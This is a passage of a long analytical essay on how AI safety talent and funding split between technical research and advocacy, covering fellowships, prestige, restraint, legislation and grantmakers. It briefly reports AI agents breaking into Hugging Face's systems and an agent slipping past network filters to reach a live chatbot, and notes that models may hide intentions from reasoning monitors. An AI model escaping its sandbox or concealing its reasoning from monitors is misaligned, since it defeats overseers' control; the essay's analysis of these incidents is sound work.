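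A third person had helped with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020, hoping for the kind of multiplying effect Kidd described. The participant whose plans this recruiter had most clearly changed soon left an unrelated job for OpenAI, to work on making AI more capable. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. But a founder who brings many more people into the field also spreads whatever mistakes its members are making.

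These replies conflict with each other as well as with Kidd. One experienced person ranks leadership highest in status, while another ranks founders near the bottom. Both could be right if the field honours leaders who were researchers first, which would fit Kidd's examples. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* agrees with Kidd about rewards, reporting that leading an organisation often brings no more than being a technical researcher does. But it also found no solid evidence that there are too few founders. Apparently nobody has measured status directly, for instance by asking people in the field which of two people with invented careers they would rather hear speak.

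### The undervalued builders

Kidd's argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field is biased towards builders. One reader agreed with him that the field "vastly undervalues building things" compared with climbing intellectual ladders, such as writing for LessWrong or getting through Anthropic's recruitment process. If "builder" includes people who create organisations, then builders lack prestige in the field.

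The narrower, technical sense of "building" avoids that problem, but it doesn't include writing essays, and Kidd put prolific writers at the top alongside researchers. A field that honours original ideas would give high status to researchers and essayists and low status to managers and lobbyists, as Kidd describes. It would also produce the tilt toward research that Green-Lowe found among non-technical staff. A preference for original ideas therefore explains more of the pattern than a preference for building does.

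Another commenter described a different source of prestige. A company learns from its customers whether its product is any good, but an AI safety nonprofit learns mainly from its funders, the AI companies and what people in the San Francisco Bay Area admire. This commenter thought the AI companies had largely captured that local admiration, because they employ most of the best safety researchers, their work looks obviously important, and even machine learning specialists with no interest in safety want jobs there.

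If many building jobs are also prestigious, prestige and a love of building would often lead people to the same job. An engineer who joins Anthropic's safety team may want to make things, or may want impressive colleagues and a well-known employer. Two other kinds of job offer could separate these motives. People who love building should be willing to do it at an obscure nonprofit for the same pay. If prestige is the motive, a policy job at Anthropic should appeal nearly as much as an engineering one to someone qualified for both. Employers must have records of such offers, but nobody seems to have published them.

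### Fellowships in 2026

Eight months after Clay's essay, three organisers of training programmes published *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, 2026). They estimated that about 20 research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven programmes for other roles would take about 300. Those seven train journalists, communicators, founders, organisers of university groups, and people heading for policy jobs in Washington or Brussels. In the same post they announced a new programme for "generalists", by which they mean managers, operators, organisers and founders, so they had a reason to find a shortage.

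The ratio of roughly 7 or 8 to 1 compares research with everything else, not technical with non-technical work. Topaz and colleagues count governance research fellowships, such as GovAI's, as research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships of all kinds and guesses that several hundred people finish them each year. If the April estimate includes 300 of those people as research fellows, moving them to the non-technical group would leave 1,700 to 2,200 technical fellows and 600 others, a ratio of about 3 or 4 to 1.

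In one year, the research fellowships alone would train about 2,000 people, roughly twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field. MATS reports that 80% of the people it trained before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the same share of all fellows did so, 1,600 people would join the field in one year. Some fellows must be counted more than once, since Topaz and colleagues describe a normal career as a climb through several programmes. Some programmes are also part-time, and McAleese's count missed some people. But unless the field is growing extremely fast, many people who follow the approved route will not find a job in AI safety.

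Employers say they struggle to fill non-research posts. According to Topaz and colleagues, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the basic requirements (general competence, commitment to the mission and a good deal of knowledge about AI safety). They base this on their own experience and on anecdotes from organisations they chose not to name.

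If these reports are accurate, money isn't the reason those posts are empty. Hundreds of people want the jobs, so a preference for research among the applicants isn't the whole explanation either. Employers want someone who already knows the field, and people usually get to know it through a research fellowship. Topaz and colleagues accept that organisations can hire outsiders for finance or law, but argue that someone who runs a training programme needs to recognise opportunities an outsider would miss.

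Others suspect that employers have not looked very hard. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* originally stated that almost no pools of experienced field-builders existed outside AI safety and effective altruism. A reader replied that environmental, labour, religious and voter registration movements have been organising people for decades and employ tens of thousands of organisers. The review's writer, who had been around AI safety for only four months, answered that such people exist but are hard to find because they have no common job title or meeting place. An employer could test this cheaply by advertising one post through a trade union network and comparing the applicants with the usual ones.

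Pathfinder, one of the seven programmes, is meant to support people who run AI safety groups at universities, yet Topaz and colleagues report that the vast majority of its fellows intend to become researchers. Prestige could explain this, but there are other possible reasons. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that most of these organisers study computer science or a related field and that technical jobs tend to pay better, so they would have good reason to choose research even if it carried no prestige.

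### The Generator Residency

Kairos, which supports AI safety groups, and the research centre Constellation ran the new programme, the Generator Residency, in Berkeley from June to August 2026. The organisers planned for 15 to 30 participants, who would spend a few weeks meeting people in the field and refining a proposal, then carry out a project with a budget and a mentor. They hoped to place most of those who wanted jobs within a year of the programme's end, so nobody can judge that result before the summer of 2027.

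Residents were to receive $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Constellation's Astra fellowship for researchers pays about $8,000 a month for five months, according to *Astra fellowship apply by May 3rd*. Given rents in Berkeley, free housing may well be worth the difference. When a generalist programme pays about as well as a research one in the same building, applicants have one less reason to prefer research. If the same people apply to both and nearly always choose Astra when accepted to both, prestige or taste becomes a more likely explanation, although Astra's longer term and its record of finding people jobs would also count in its favour.

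The residency may not make the field less technical. Its suggested projects included conferences, recruitment systems for small organisations, travel grants for students, a fund for researchers' computing costs and a route into policy careers. Most of these help the existing field grow. For example, a better recruiter at an interpretability laboratory will hire more interpretability researchers. None of the suggested projects was a campaign for restraint. A funder who wants more advocacy would therefore have to fund it directly, since raising the status of managers and founders could leave advocacy as scarce as before.

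### Why researchers avoid studying people

In *Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues asked researchers more directly what stops them from collecting data from people through experiments, interviews or fieldwork, which is a less fashionable kind of work. They surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They wanted to know why so few researchers in these fields do such work when the harms they worry about happen to people.

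Respondents rated how much each of twelve obstacles had affected them, from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Effects on publication averaged 1.0 and effects on their careers 0.93, among the lowest ratings. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people work with AI that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Given that difference in cost, researchers would study models more often than people even if they valued both kinds of work equally.

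Taste and training also had an effect. Respondents rated how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, ranging from the erosion of people's skills to human extinction. When a risk was serious and current, the 26 sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than other methods. The 32 technical researchers also favored methods involving people in those cases, by about 0.42 points. For a serious but future risk, their estimated preference fell to 0.09 points, which is close to none. Technical researchers also collaborated less with other disciplines.

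Some interviewees described pressure related to prestige. One, in a theoretical group, avoided human studies because colleagues would assume she was there "because I'm a woman" and dismiss her work as women's research. Another had a supervisor who cared only about improving benchmark scores, and was quietly fitting other interests into what looked like an ordinary AI doctorate. A third said that mentors had opposed working with human subjects. The pressure was severe for these people, even though the survey average was low.

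The ratings may understate the importance of status. Someone who absorbed the view that interviews are soft, and so never considered doing any, would have no career damage to report. Bo and colleagues also recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and their interviewees volunteered, so people hostile to human research were probably less likely to take part. Still, respondents could have cited career concerns, and they mostly cited time and money instead.

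The study also separates research on people from a preference for building, since an experiment on whether a chatbot manipulates its users might lead to a better chatbot or to a ban on it. The results support the narrower idea that technical researchers undervalue evidence they were not trained to collect. Bo and colleagues suggest that fellowships add tracks for human research, partly to show that prestigious programmes value it. Since time and money were the biggest obstacles, those tracks would need larger budgets as well as a better reputation.

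### A close-knit community

Sociologists and network researchers have studied the field from outside. According to a summary from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues there examined four areas in which people in AI safety develop and spread their ideas: forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They concluded that people drawn to effective altruism, existential risk and concern for the far future had merged into a single community, which sustains itself by recruiting members and producing knowledge in its own way.

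*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the 2024 paper by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography that found close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone would come to think alike. The 2024 paper opens with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of technology. She joins a reading group, then the forums, and ends up building language models at a company while reading about safety in her spare time. Each step would plausibly make the next one look normal.

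Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth without studying others, so their work can show how that community passes on its idea of a good career, but not whether this process made the field technical. Economists and climate activists also have jargon, reputations and favourite career paths. Testing the causal claim would require finding a similarly close community that values campaigning and checking whether its newcomers become campaigners. Forecasting and prize essays also seem unlikely to reveal a preference for building.

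Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the safety and ethics research communities are. They took 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled them as safety or ethics by their keywords, and mapped who co-wrote papers with whom. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. If the two sides are about the same size, random pairing would give about 50%, so the separation is large.

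Safety and ethics researchers are less likely to meet by chance. Roytburg and Miller found that five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

The claim that a few people hold safety and ethics research together is weaker than it first appears. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of that concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general, with a few very prolific authors connecting everyone else. Removing those authors would also damage links within each field.

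The map also doesn't show why safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers separately. People write papers with colleagues in the same department who have the same skills, and they would do so even if there were no difference in prestige. Nor is the split between safety and ethics the same as the one between building and restraint, because both sides include people who design systems and people who want to limit them. Roytburg and Miller also left out journals, preprints and the policy reports where much of the work on restraint appears. A better test of status would follow authors over time to see whether junior researchers move toward a topic after its leading figures win jobs and grants.

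In December 2025 the AI news site Transformer published *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, reporter Celia Ford's account of why such boundaries persist. It describes funders, researchers and company staff who share offices, friends and sometimes partners in a few cities. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new research team, told Ford it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also the largest funder of the community the article criticises.

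Altair's remark is about saving time, and it would apply whichever work he admired. But if everyone hires people they know, and most of those people came through research programmes, the next group of employees will mostly be researchers too.

Ford's best example of fashion is interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models at universities, had joked in 2024 that some academics were taking it up because students need advisers, funders need someone to fund, and there is free pizza. Even a researcher with no preference for building would respond to all of these incentives.

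In the same week, Google DeepMind announced that it was effectively pulling back from some of its interpretability work. If students had been following prestige, fewer of them should have applied to study interpretability after the announcement, with the steepest fall among those who had never worked on it. People drawn to the work itself should have kept applying. Some students would have left because they accepted DeepMind's reasons, not because the field had lost prestige, so an interviewer would need to ask what they thought of those reasons. MATS and other programmes record which topics applicants choose, and could compare those choices in the years before and after the announcement.

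## Weighing the reasons for technical work that do not depend on taste

Someone who doesn't enjoy building or care about prestige could still choose technical alignment research. She may be better at it than at anything else, or doubt that anyone can slow AI down, or fear that campaigners will discredit the cause. If reasons like these are strong enough, the field's tilt toward technical work needs no psychological explanation.

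### Comparative advantage and the next recruit

An experienced machine learning engineer who becomes a lobbyist leaves much of her expertise unused. By the principle of comparative advantage, she should do the work in which her edge over other people is largest, even if another kind of work matters more in general. The pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues measured among scientists suggests that such moves do carry a loss.

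Suppose an average technical researcher would be only 30% as effective as an average advocate if she switched to advocacy. She should stay in research unless the next average advocate is worth more than 3.3 times the next average researcher. A student who could become equally good at either job should choose advocacy if the next advocate is worth more than the next researcher.

If a funder gives technical work three times the weight of advocacy and returns are logarithmic, the 7.6 to 1 ratio in McAleese's count makes the next advocate worth about 2.5 times the next technical researcher. The engineer should then stay where she is, and the student should go into advocacy. So even if everyone already in the field chose correctly, the field can still be sending newcomers into the wrong kind of work.

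Most newcomers have more training or experience than this student. About half the people MATS accepts are working professionals, and many of the others presumably have computing degrees, so their thresholds probably lie between 1 and 3.3. Training time also matters if the next few years are decisive. In a four-year window, a job that takes two years to learn leaves two years of useful work, while one that takes six months leaves three and a half. The job that is quickest to learn may well be engineering for a recent computer science graduate, but it is advocacy for a former congressional aide, and a field that recruits mainly through research fellowships won't reach many former aides.

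Technical experience has some value outside research. A member of Congress who knows little about language models might trust an interpretability researcher more than a professional campaigner. Clay noticed that many people now in policy and advocacy began as researchers. This is a decent reason to train students technically first, provided some of them later leave research and there is still time for a second career.

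### Whether a slowdown would help

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued in a 2023 essay that a pause in AI development would probably backfire. In her view, alignment researchers make progress by trying methods on real models and seeing what goes wrong. They had little to experiment on before large language models, and she thought poorly of the work they produced then. She argued that a pause would put them back in that position. She also expected any realistic pause to bind only some countries, so the least cautious researchers would go to work for laboratories it didn't cover. And if manufacturers kept making chips, developers would end the pause with a stockpile of computing power and advance quickly, just when researchers most needed gradual change.

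Her point about experiments greatly affects how much slowing development would help. Suppose researchers need four more years, at their present pace, to make very capable AI safe, and developers will build it in two. Research must then double its speed relative to development. Doubling the pace of research would achieve this, as would halving the pace of development. Making research 41% faster and development 29% slower would also work, and may be easier than either. But if halving the pace of development also halved the pace of research, the slowdown would gain nothing. If it slowed research by a quarter, the relative speed of research would rise by half, which is useful but not enough.

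Events since 2023 give Belrose some support. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, they exposed weaknesses that the owner of a real research environment had not fixed. But researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models. A slowdown that kept those models available for study would probably hinder research much less than it hindered development, at least for a year or two.

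The problem of stockpiled chips depends on how the restriction is designed. If developers would otherwise quadruple the computing power in their largest training runs every year, a two-year ban on larger runs, with no limit on chips, could be followed by a sixteenfold jump. A rule that capped each year's increase would prevent that jump while it stayed in force.

The race between countries is harder to design around. In one version of this objection, which Grace took from the blogger Scott Alexander, pressure from safety advocates would mostly slow the friendliest and most careful American companies, so reckless developers would build advanced AI first. The strength of the objection depends on the length of the delay. A laboratory with a six-month lead can spend nearly six months on safety and still be first, so the objection is weak against a unilateral pause of three weeks but strong against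 one of three years. Grace also suspected that people who raise such objections tend to treat any nonzero force as irresistible, dismissing a delay because it can't last forever or a regulation because some project will escape it. She admitted that this might be unfair.

Delay would also deprive people of whatever benefits AI would have brought them. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths. Even counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would also have removed a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the threshold rises to 0.85 points. Anyone who puts the risk from AI at 10% or more should find the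 lost benefits a weak objection, unless they think researchers would waste the year.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace replied to people who think restraint is impossible by arguing that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She listed valuable ones that she guessed were far less advanced than they could be because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, gene drives and new recreational drugs.

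Grace wrote that the American Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban originated in a 1960s trial in which researchers gave an experimental vaccine to 21 children and three developed rheumatic fever, one of the diseases it was meant to prevent. In 1979 the agency prohibited strep A material in a class of bacterial vaccines, a rule it withdrew in 2005. A small trial of a newer vaccine went ahead before then, so the rule was less absolute than Grace implied. No vaccine reached the market for many years after the withdrawal, so the science must also have been difficult. Still, the case shows that one regulator can discourage valuable research for a generation. That may also have led to a great many deaths, so people who oppose slowing AI could cite the case too.

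Early genetic engineers restrained themselves. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for riskier experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. The moratorium lasted about seven months and involved a fairly small number of laboratories that depended heavily on public grants. AI companies are richer and answer to investors, but they could copy the sequence of stopping, agreeing on precautions and starting again.

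Grace found human cloning and genetic manipulation especially notable because countries barely pursue them, even without explicit coordination, though they could make a country more competitive. After a scientist in China announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Rival countries have all held back, but they had little to lose by doing so. A country that edited embryos would wait twenty years for any advantage, whereas an AI company can sell a better model the same week. A single breach also did limited harm, while the people who fear AI most think one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe.

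She offered penicillin as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. That delay happened because hardly anyone saw its value, whereas nobody is overlooking AI. Her list also leaves out technologies that people tried and failed to slow, so it shows that restraint has happened, but not how often it works.

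### OpenAI's pauses and the draft SAFE AI Act

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) provides two closer comparisons. The company says it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of the Hugging Face break-in and because early evidence suggested that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence that the models were aligned. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

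On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced that pause, another of its agents found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot during a training task for which it had been given only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI admitted in a report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that its safety argument had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had checked the repair and attacked the system to look for other holes. This pause ended on 1 October. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company was training its most advanced models again, with tighter security and no internet access.

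Together the pauses lasted about 25 days, and some work continued during the first. OpenAI stopped expensive training without first getting its rivals to do the same, which counts against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI was repairing its own security and decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. They therefore don't show whether a company would hold back for a year while a competitor overtook it.

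A law could remove that choice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft SAFE AI Act as the first American bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. The act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The centre could also require a given level of human oversight, and so in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. A limit on growth would also address much of Belrose's worry about a sudden jump after a pause, since developers could not use the whole stockpile at once.

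The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, and the bill would bind only companies within reach of American law. It therefore doesn't prove that restraint is feasible, but funders who still call restraint politically unthinkable are out of date. In December 2022 Grace was only asking people to think about slowing AI down, and four years later members of both parties have put their names to a way of doing it.

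### What a popular movement might cost

Advocacy can also do harm, which is a more serious objection than that it may fail. Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written two weeks before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for the general public in September 2025, that the policies that would make AI safer keep changing as the technology changes. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of computing power, would by then have been demanding something unworkable. But members commit to specific demands and tend to treat a change as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths. Leaders of an AI safety movement would struggle to justify a new demand, or even to tell whether the old one had worked, because they couldn't measure a fall in the risk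 of extinction.

Leicht expected other causes to take over such a movement, because fear for jobs and dislike of technology companies draw in more people than arguments about losing control of AI. He also thought the movement would damage existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and he believed they did so partly because the opposition looked like genuine popular feeling. If safety funders had organised that opposition, their opponents could have called it fake. Finally, he feared that voters and officials would blame sober policy experts for whatever protesters did, especially when the same donors paid both. He wanted narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, as Encode does for young people.

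Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, had raised a related worry during the 2023 debate over a pause. He described two futures, which he said he had exaggerated. In one, the AI safety community understands advanced models best, and when the public demands regulation, it has competent people ready to write and run it. In the other, AI safety comes to resemble the environmental movement, reaching more people but driving away machine learning researchers, obstructing useful alignment work because it might also speed AI up, and getting blunt regulations with many loopholes. Ngo also wanted AI to develop more slowly, and he asked campaigners to watch their effect on the field's culture, not to stop campaigning.

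Both of Ngo's futures could be described with the opposite mood. A community that knows the models intimately might make small advances, too late, while training people for AI companies. A movement like environmentalism might get national laws passed and move a great deal of money into cleaner methods, as environmentalists have done. Ngo's later opinion was also not simply against public work. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes him, from interviews two years before the article, as saying that the field had put too much weight on fundraising and back-room deals and too little on its public image.

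That article, from April 2026, argues for a much broader coalition of ordinary people. Its main argument is that quiet expert persuasion left a gap that industry lobbyists and populists have filled. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told the site that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. The people most willing to fight are those already affected by AI, such as graduates who can't find work or women depicted in fake pornographic images. In one national poll, voters viewed AI less favourably on balance than the immigration agency ICE. A San Francisco protest that March, with signs about computer chips and superintelligence, drew a couple of hundred people at most.

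In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. McCoy can use this to argue that such an unpopular cause can't win without allies, and Leicht can use it to argue that allies who rank the risk last will drop it in the first negotiation.

An attack in April 2026 also severely tested his fear of guilt by association. Somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argued that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and noted that decades of alarming messages about the climate have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect. The comparison is reassuring but loose, since climate campaigners rarely predict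 that everyone will die within a few years.

The attack didn't keep lawmakers away, whatever damage it did. On 16 September a group of organisations sent the Senate a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) posted on its website. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as the Center for AI Safety's political arm and FAR.AI, a technical research group. They asked for binding safety standards set by government, compulsory independent evaluations, and no weakening of state laws. They mentioned chatbot safety for children only as one of several further measures that deserve attention. The allies had therefore not pushed frontier risk aside, contrary to what Leicht's argument suggests. But a coalition of existing organisations with their own members is much closer to his alternative than to a mass movement.

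It's also unclear how much credit any campaign deserves for the bills that followed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the Democratic congressman Don Beyer attributed the urgency to recent AI incidents and warnings from experts. Jacobs mentioned Americans' concern and models that break out of test environments. If the incidents were the main cause, the advocates contributed by having usable proposals ready when politicians wanted them, which takes briefings and drafting more than crowds.

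A funder can express the risk of backfire as a discount. If an advocacy effort does some good with probability 1 − *q* and equal harm with probability *q*, its expected value is 1 − 2*q* times what it would be without the risk. A 25% chance of backfiring halves the expected value, and a 50% chance reduces it to zero. Leicht's arguments might justify a *q* near 50% for a mass movement with a fixed demand, but they justify a far smaller one for a person who explains whistleblower law to congressional staff, which is the kind of expert advocacy he praises.

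### Building that serves restraint

Some technical work makes restraint possible. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra because it had evidence that the model might be dangerously good at hacking, and it would not have had that evidence without evaluators. A government that wants to limit the growth of capabilities must first measure them. If it limits computing power instead, it needs the chip verification that MIRI's governance team has been working on.

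Tests in turn depend on somebody having the authority and the will to act on a bad result. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind aviation and nuclear engineers use, though OpenAI called that an aspiration. At present the company judges its own case. The organisations that wrote to the Senate wanted a law requiring outsiders to judge it, and lobbying for such a law is advocacy.

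However, not all safety engineering contributes to restraint. OpenAI's pauses ended because its engineers finished the new barriers and monitors. If they had failed, the models would have stayed off for longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out a sequence of protections, from sealed research environments to safeguards on released products, and each makes it safer to keep developing AI. Whether that is good depends on how well they work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the company relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, which research by Anthropic and others has shown to be an unreliable guide to the model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that it designs training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. If he is too optimistic, the monitors have shortened a pause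 without removing the danger that prompted it.

A funder can sort technical proposals by asking what would happen if the project delivered bad news. An evaluator is working for restraint if the findings go to a regulator with the power to halt a release, and may be if they go only to the product team, depending on the company. Moving the 110 evaluations and control staff in McAleese's count from the technical side to the advocates' side, which has 79 people, lowers the ratio of technical staff to the other group from 7.6 to 1 to 2.6 to 1. Even on this count, the most favourable one, only 79 people have the job of seeing that someone acts on the results.

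### When AI systems do the research

Another reason for technical work is that much of it remains undone. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

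A technical researcher can fairly conclude from METR's judgement that the field needs better safeguards soon because capabilities are growing, and an advocate of restraint can just as fairly conclude that people are safe today because capability is limited and that governments should keep it limited until something else can protect them. The judgement also weakens Belrose's 2023 view that alignment was going well enough to make a pause unnecessary.

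Better safeguards may not require more human researchers. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents, working as alignment researchers at Anthropic, had reduced ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. Progress on these failures could be scored, as it could on the problems that kept Bob's grant going in Wentworth's story. If a funder can get such results by paying for computing power, adding another human to do the same work is worth less than it was a year ago. If agents did as much of this work as 5,400 people would, alongside 600 humans, and returns were logarithmic, one more human would add a tenth of what he would have added without the agents.

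Other human researchers may become more valuable, depending on how fast returns diminish. A project might take 100 days, with 80 spent on experiments that agents could run and 20 on choosing the question and checking the answer. With agents, one person could finish five such projects in the time that one used to take. Under the earlier rule that returns fall with the power *e* of the total, multiplying everyone's output by *k* multiplies the value of hiring another person by *k*<sup>1−*e*</sup>. With *k* = 5, the next person is worth 2.2 times as much as before if *e* is 0.5, the same if *e* is 1, and a fifth as much if *e* is 2. So even if AI makes each safety researcher five times as productive, that is not by itself a reason to hire more of them.

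Returns probably diminish quickly on fixes for failures that agents can already measure and reduce, but they may diminish slowly on problems nobody yet knows how to score, such as whether a model that passes every test is waiting for a chance to misbehave. So automation strengthens Wentworth's case for people who can work on hard problems, and weakens the case for funding many people to do ordinary experiments.

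AI agents can write policy commentary too, and Green-Lowe already thought there was too much of it. Agents are less likely to replace an advocate whom a senator's staff have known for years and trust. If that is right, automation lowers the value of the next ordinary researcher, technical or not, relative to the next good advocate. Automation also speeds up AI development. If it doubled the pace of both alignment research and development, researchers would be no better placed than before, and lawmakers would have half as much time to act.

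### How large a tilt the reasons support

Comparative advantage is a good reason for most trained researchers to stay where they are. It is little help in deciding where to send students, and it gets weaker each year as new people arrive who could have trained for something else. The difficulty of restraint is a good reason to expect little from a campaign for an immediate worldwide halt. It is a much weaker objection to compulsory evaluations, emergency powers or gradual limits on growth, all of which are now in draft legislation. The lost benefits of AI are a persuasive reason mostly to people who think the risk is tiny.

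These reasons could justify a mostly technical field. If they persuade a funder to give technical work three times the weight of advocacy, then with logarithmic returns the funder should want about 200 advocates alongside the 604 technical staff in McAleese's table. There are 79. The risk of backfire, *q*, narrows the gap. If *q* is 25%, the right ratio becomes 6 to 1, or about 100 advocates. The same funder would have to believe that *q* is about 30%, averaged over everything advocates do, including quiet briefings, to justify the actual ratio of 7.6 to 1. Justifying the 17 to 1 ratio for groups that campaign mainly for restraint would take a *q* of about 41%. Someone who accepts all of Leicht's argument could believe the risk is that high for mass protest, but it is hard to believe for advocacy as a whole after a year in which lawmakers took up much of what safety advocates had asked for.

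A funder who gives technical work six or seven times the weight of advocacy, perhaps because she expects a technical solution soon, can reasonably keep the overall split between the two. But she should want the technical money to go to hard problems, to evaluations that can stop a release, and to computing power for the experiments that AI agents now do well. If her technical grants mostly pay more people to run those experiments by hand, her reasons for favoring technical work do not support her portfolio.

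## Auditing the people who make the grants

Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world decide which AI safety projects receive grants, and most of them work for a handful of funders. When they judge proposals, they weigh technical work, advocacy and the risk of backfire, usually without writing the weights down. If they share a blind spot, an applicant they reject may have no other funder to turn to.

### Green-Lowe's census

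In 2025 Green-Lowe looked up the staff of five funders that, in his view, supplied the vast majority of AI safety money: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He used LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies. He counted only the people who handled AI governance if he could tell who they were, and otherwise everyone who seemed to evaluate grants.

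To count as a full expert in political advocacy, a person needed several years of full-time work in politics or government, including some experience of directly persuading people to adopt a political position. Governance research did not count, even at a Washington think tank. He labeled people with two to four years of advocacy, or an unclear record, "close calls" and counted each as half an expert. People with about a year of internships and side projects each counted as 15% of an expert. He classed people as researchers if they had spent most of their careers reading and writing long, abstract documents.

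| Green-Lowe's category | People | Equivalent advocates | Equivalent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political advocacy expert | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close call | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

The result is 3.8 researchers for every advocate. It depends heavily on the five close calls, which included unfilled positions at Longview. If all five were advocates, the ratio would be 2.2 to 1, and if all five were researchers, it would be 8.6 to 1. Green-Lowe also set a lower bar for researchers than for advocates. He counted some recent graduates as full researchers because most of their experience came from college, but he counted someone with a year of political work as only 0.15 of an advocate. A stricter definition of a researcher would lower the ratio. But reweighting would not change his finding that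 only one person at five funders clearly had a career in political advocacy.

He also looked for people who had learned to make grants at an ordinary foundation and found none. One person had spent a decade raising money for mainstream charities, and a few others had worked for such charities in different jobs. Everyone else with grantmaking experience seemed to have gained it within effective altruism or on other causes.

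### Two ratios that match

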